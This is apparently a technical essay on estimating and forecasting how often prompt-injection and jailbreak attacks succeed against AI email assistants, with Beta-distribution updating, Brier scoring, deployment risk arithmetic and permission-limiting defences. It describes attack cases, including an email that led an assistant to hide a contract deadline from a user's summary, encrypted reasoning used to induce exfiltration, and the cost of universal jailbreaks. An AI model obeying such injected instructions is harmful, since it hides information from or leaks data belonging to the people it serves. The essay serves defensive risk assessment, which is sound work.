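The developer is unsure about the 1%, and the estimate should include that uncertainty. The Beta distribution is a standard way to do this, because it spreads belief over every possible success rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), so Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1%. With Beta(1, 99), there is about a 50% chance that the rate is below 0.7% and about a 5% chance that it is above 3%.

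Updating it takes only addition. After s successful attacks and f failed ones,

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

| Result of the developer's tests | New distribution | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | Beta(1, 99) | 1.00% |
| 20 attacks, none succeeds | Beta(1, 119) | 0.83% |
| 20 attacks, one succeeds | Beta(2, 118) | 1.67% |
| 300 attacks, none succeeds | Beta(1, 399) | 0.25% |

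Twenty failed attacks lower the estimate only slightly, because a model with a 1% rate would usually resist 20 attacks anyway. One success among the 20 would raise the estimate four times as much as 20 failures lower it. The rule assumes that the attacks are independent and as good as the tester's. If the 20 attacks are really four ideas, each reworded five times, the developer should count closer to four failures, which lowers the mean only to 0.96%.

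The starting estimate matters a lot when there are few tests. A developer who began at 5%, with Beta(1, 19), would estimate 2.5% after 20 failed attacks, three times as high as the developer who began at 1%. After 300 failed attacks, their estimates would be close, at 0.31% and 0.25%.

### From the rate back to the forecast

To check the 80%, the developer has to convert the attack success rate per attempt into a number of broken scenarios, which depends on how the weaknesses are spread across scenarios. Suppose 35% of the email assistant's scenarios are weak, which is Opus 4.5's scenario coverage in the Arena, and the rest are immune. An average success rate of 0.83% then means 2.4% in the weak scenarios, so 50 tries would break a weak scenario about 70% of the time. The tester can therefore expect to break about five of the 20 scenarios.

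The true rate could be well above or below 0.83%, so the last step is to average over the Beta(1, 119) distribution. This gives about a 36% chance that the tester breaks at most two scenarios, so the developer who said 80% was much too confident. To keep a probability of about 80%, they would have to say "at most six".

This figure depends on rough assumptions, and a developer with good reason to trust the filter might settle on 50%. Returning to 80% would require much more evidence.

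### When the belief expires

The forecast applies to one version of one product. It should have an expiry date and should lapse early if the developer changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool or permission, or learns of a new kind of attack.

Such attacks appear often. In August 2026, Willison described a paper in which researchers got a model to think about sending data to an outside server, then fed its encrypted reasoning into another model, which was much more likely to obey instructions found there. An assistant that passes reasoning between models would need new tests, even if it had resisted many ordinary injections. Rankings also go out of date quickly. By late July, Opus 5 had beaten the record that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5 in June.

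An expired belief is still useful after a minor model update. The developer could halve both numbers in the distribution, from Beta(1, 119) to Beta(0.5, 59.5), which keeps the mean at 0.83% but gives new results more weight. One success in the next 20 attacks would then raise the mean to 1.9%, compared with 1.4% under the old distribution. A new tool is a bigger change because nobody has attacked it yet, so the developer should give it a new starting rate and ignore the old tests.

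### Scoring forecasts

When the tester reports back, the developer can grade the forecast with the Brier score. For a single forecast this is

(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the tester breaks four scenarios, "at most two" was false. A developer who had given it 80% scores 0.64, and one who had given it 36% scores 0.13.

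A forecaster can't improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. If a claim has a true probability t and the forecast is f, the expected score is t(1 − t) + (f − t)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when f equals t.

A developer's overall Brier score is the average of the scores for their individual forecasts. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A developer who gives 80% to every claim averages 0.16 if 80% of the claims come true, and 0.34 if only half do. About 20 forecasts are enough to notice an error that large, since a well-calibrated developer would see ten or fewer of 20 such claims come true only about 0.3% of the time.

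A good score can also come from easy questions. *Backtest*, a personal project that scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 questions about recent events, warns that the correct answer to 16 of them was yes. A system that gave every question a 70% chance of yes would have done well, scoring 0.17, without knowing anything about them.

Few teams will hire a tester 20 times, but they can practise on published results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by November 2026, and its researchers run the same private benchmarks on each new release. A team could write down forecasts such as these:

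- In the results of Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, at least one model will have a scenario coverage below 35%.
- In Anthropic's next system card, the new model's rate on the IPI benchmark within 15 attempts will be below 1.0%, the rate for Fable 5.1.
- OpenAI's next flagship model will score below 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Astra's figure, on the tracker's test of chemical misuse.

The last of these is about jailbreaks, so it gives practice in forecasting but little information about injection. Each forecast also needs a rule for what happens if the publisher changes the test. Opus 5's rate on the IPI benchmark more than doubled between two cards, so a loosely worded forecast could have been right under one card and wrong under the other.

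### How well people have forecast robustness

Only one scored forecast of resistance to attack appears to be public, and it was about images. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. One benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, measured how accurately a system classified small pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. The forecasters expected 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

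Robustness was the only one of the four results to fall short of the forecast, but it did so only slightly and stayed within the forecasters' 90% interval. They were far too pessimistic about capability. On competition mathematics they expected 12.7% and the best system reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. One forecasting question about images can't establish a general tendency, but it is a reason not to assume that resistance improves as fast as everything else.

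The contest also included questions about 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored only mathematics and MMLU. The general lessons are still useful. Experts who wrote down numerical forecasts, with a little money at stake, did better than he had expected from hallway conversations the year before. He thinks most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow. He also reminds himself that progress can go backwards, because a new model may be better in one respect and worse in another.

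Most later forecasts don't cover resistance to attack. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, none of whom had to predict it. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but worse on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for autonomy, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are very few. A fourth question had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

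Machine learning security specialists have made predictions about prompt injection, but few that can be scored. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked roughly two dozen researchers for the worst outcome they expected that year. The most popular answers were malicious code and stolen data. Among the few who were more specific, Yiming Zhang guessed that damages would stay under $10 million, and Juliette Pluto predicted that no indirect injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications, but neither gave a probability. Jagielski hoped to return to the predictions at the end of the year, but no follow-up seems to be public.

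In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler (2026) says the first big AI hack "could" be an injection that spreads between assistants that read email. This may be a useful warning, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because it only says what "could" happen.

One source, the play-money prediction market *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and "prompt injection" attacks*, does give probabilities. It uses a question from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and it put the chance of such a system at 22% by January 2026 and 51% by January 2027. So little play money was at stake that a single enthusiast could have set those probabilities, so they are weak evidence of expert opinion.

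Nobody has a forecasting record good enough to justify a narrow range for a model's resistance next year, so developers should keep their own ranges wide until the scores on their past forecasts justify narrower ones.

### What a rate means for a deployed product

Once the assistant is live, what matters is the chance that any attack succeeds. At a 0.5% rate, 500 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 92%, but only if every attempt faces the same odds. Suppose instead that the weaknesses are as concentrated as Opus 4.5's seemed to be in the Arena, with a rate of about 1.4% in 13 of 37 scenarios and zero in the others. The same 500 attempts then give very different answers:

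| Where the 500 attempts go | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Any scenario, if all are equally weak | 92% |
| One scenario, which may be weak or immune | 35% |
| One scenario that is weak | 99.9% |
| Ten scenarios, 50 attempts at each | 86% |

Concentration helps a product that can do only one harmful thing, because that thing may be among the immune scenarios. It helps much less with an assistant that can send email, change a calendar, approve payments and delete files, since at least one of those actions is likely to be weak, and an attacker who finds it can stop wasting attempts on the rest. Each added capability gives the attacker another chance to succeed, even if the model's average rate stays the same.

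The number of attempts is often harder to estimate than the rate. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) points out that experts at OWASP, a software security organisation, rank injection first among the risks of language-model applications, but it ranks twelfth in the public record of incidents. The attacks may be rare, or victims may not notice or report them. A developer should therefore try a low and a high estimate of the number of attempts and see whether the decision changes.

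### Making the estimate matter less

Suppose the assistant will face 120 attacks in a year, all as good as those in the contest. If the developer's belief is Beta(1, b), the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds is k/(b + k). For the developer who began at 1% and saw 20 attacks fail, b is 119 and the chance is 50%. For the one who began at 5%, b is 39 and the chance is 75%.

If a successful attack would cost $40,000, the two developers expect to lose at least $20,000 and $30,000 respectively. Suppose instead that the assistant can reach only one folder of invoices and can email only addresses the company has already approved, so that a typical successful attack costs $400. The expected losses are then $200 and $300, and the developers' disagreement about the model no longer matters much.

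Limiting what the assistant can read reduces the data an attacker could steal. Limiting outbound connections, including web links and images that load from outside servers, leaves fewer ways to send that data out. Ordinary software can enforce both limits, even if the model follows malicious instructions in an email.

With these limits, someone has to approve each new supplier's address, and the assistant can no longer answer strangers by itself. More ambitious systems have larger drawbacks. CaMeL tags each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before the agent uses a tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. A developer would also have to rewrite the agent to use CaMeL. Progent, which checks each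 tool call against a list of rules, can work with an existing agent.

There is little evidence that these systems withstand adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get round Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used only one attack template and call the result a single small data point.

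A prompt injection can also cause harm through actions that any sensible permissions would allow. In one Arena scenario, a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant sent nothing and opened nothing it shouldn't have, but the user could still have missed the deadline. Permissions won't prevent harms like this one, so the developer needs to estimate how well the model resists the injections that cause them.

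### A version for small teams

A team of three with a product to ship can get most of the benefit from an afternoon's work, without averaging over Beta distributions or hiring a tester, if it does the work in the right order.

A team should first limit the agent's permissions, because this helps even if every later estimate is wrong. The team writes down the worst thing the agent could do at a stranger's request and removes the permission that makes it possible. An approval prompt is a poor substitute because so many people click through them. Next, the team looks up how the model's family did in the latest red-teaming contest and writes a one-sentence prediction with a probability and a deadline, such as "70% that none of us can make it email a file to an outside address in 20 tries each by Friday". Team members then attempt the attack and record the prediction and the result in the same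 file as the code. They repeat the exercise whenever they change the model or add a tool.

Twenty tries each will often catch an obvious weakness but won't reveal much about a rare one. After a year, the file will contain enough forecasts to show whether the team tends to be overconfident.

### What publishers could report

Developers could make better estimates if labs and contest organisers published a few more figures, most of which they already have.

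A curve showing how the attack success rate rises with the number of attempts would be the most useful. Schneier quotes two points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Someone who saw only the first figure and assumed that attempts were independent would have predicted 38% for the second. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 is a good example, because it gives rates for different kinds of agent and numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards. On a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

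The curve should cover conversations as well as single messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models from leading developers for Cisco and found that adding multi-turn attacks changed the models' ranking. A developer who chose by the single-turn score alone might have picked the wrong model.

Each rate also needs an interval that reflects its real uncertainty. When 50 people account for most of a contest's activity, the organisers should calculate the interval by resampling participants and scenarios rather than individual attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest running each attack several times, since many failed when repeated on the same model. Reports of scenario coverage should include the number of attempts at each scenario, so that readers can tell a scenario that withstood 1,000 attacks from one that hardly anyone tried.

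Finally, publishers could say how much effort an attack took. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, an attack costing $58 worked in every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such attack and puts the likely cost above $14,000. These figures are for an unskilled attacker, and an expert could spend much less.

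No comparable price list seems to exist for injection, though developers would find one useful. A thief might spend $58 to steal a single $5,000 invoice payment, but would not spend $14,000. However, a thief who can reuse an attack will weigh its price against the total they could steal from every victim, so a high price protects an unusual product better than one with thousands of near-identical copies.

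### A survey of developers' estimates

Researchers could test directly whether developers are overconfident by asking them to estimate the results of a contest or system card shortly before publication. Existing surveys measure how worried people are, and no result can show whether they were too worried or not worried enough.

Each respondent would read a short description of a test, including the model, the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards, then give a best guess for the attack success rate and a range they are 80% sure contains it. They would also say which of two named models will do better, and how sure they are. About 80% of the ranges should contain the published figure. If only 40% do, developers are overconfident. If most results fall above the ranges, developers are also too optimistic about the models.

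Respondents should say whether each estimate came from a system card, a post, a colleague, a test or intuition. They should also name the specific cards and posts they remember, because estimates from ten people who read the same post are not independent. Comparing scores by source would show which sources are associated with accurate beliefs, although people who read system cards may differ in other ways from those who don't.

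The survey could include small experiments, such as showing half of the respondents "within one attempt" and the other half "within 100 attempts". If both groups give similar answers, developers are ignoring the number of attempts. The survey could also show last year's result to a random half of respondents to measure how much it shifts their estimates. Epoch AI suspects that an outdated baseline contributed to its forecasters' low estimates of AI companies' revenue, so any figure shown should be current.

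The main statistical problem is relying on the results of a single contest. If a few unusually skilled attackers happen to enter, all the developers surveyed will look too optimistic, even if there are a thousand of them. The survey should therefore cover many models and scenarios, and be repeated before the next contest. Recruitment can also skew the sample. Epoch AI's respondents came mostly through a newsletter and posts about AI, and a survey that recruited through security newsletters would miss developers who have never thought about prompt injection.

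To link belief to behaviour, the last question would be whether the respondent would let this model read outside email and send replies unsupervised. Some developers may estimate the risk accurately and still say yes. Better information about attack rates wouldn't change their minds, but tighter default permissions would protect them.
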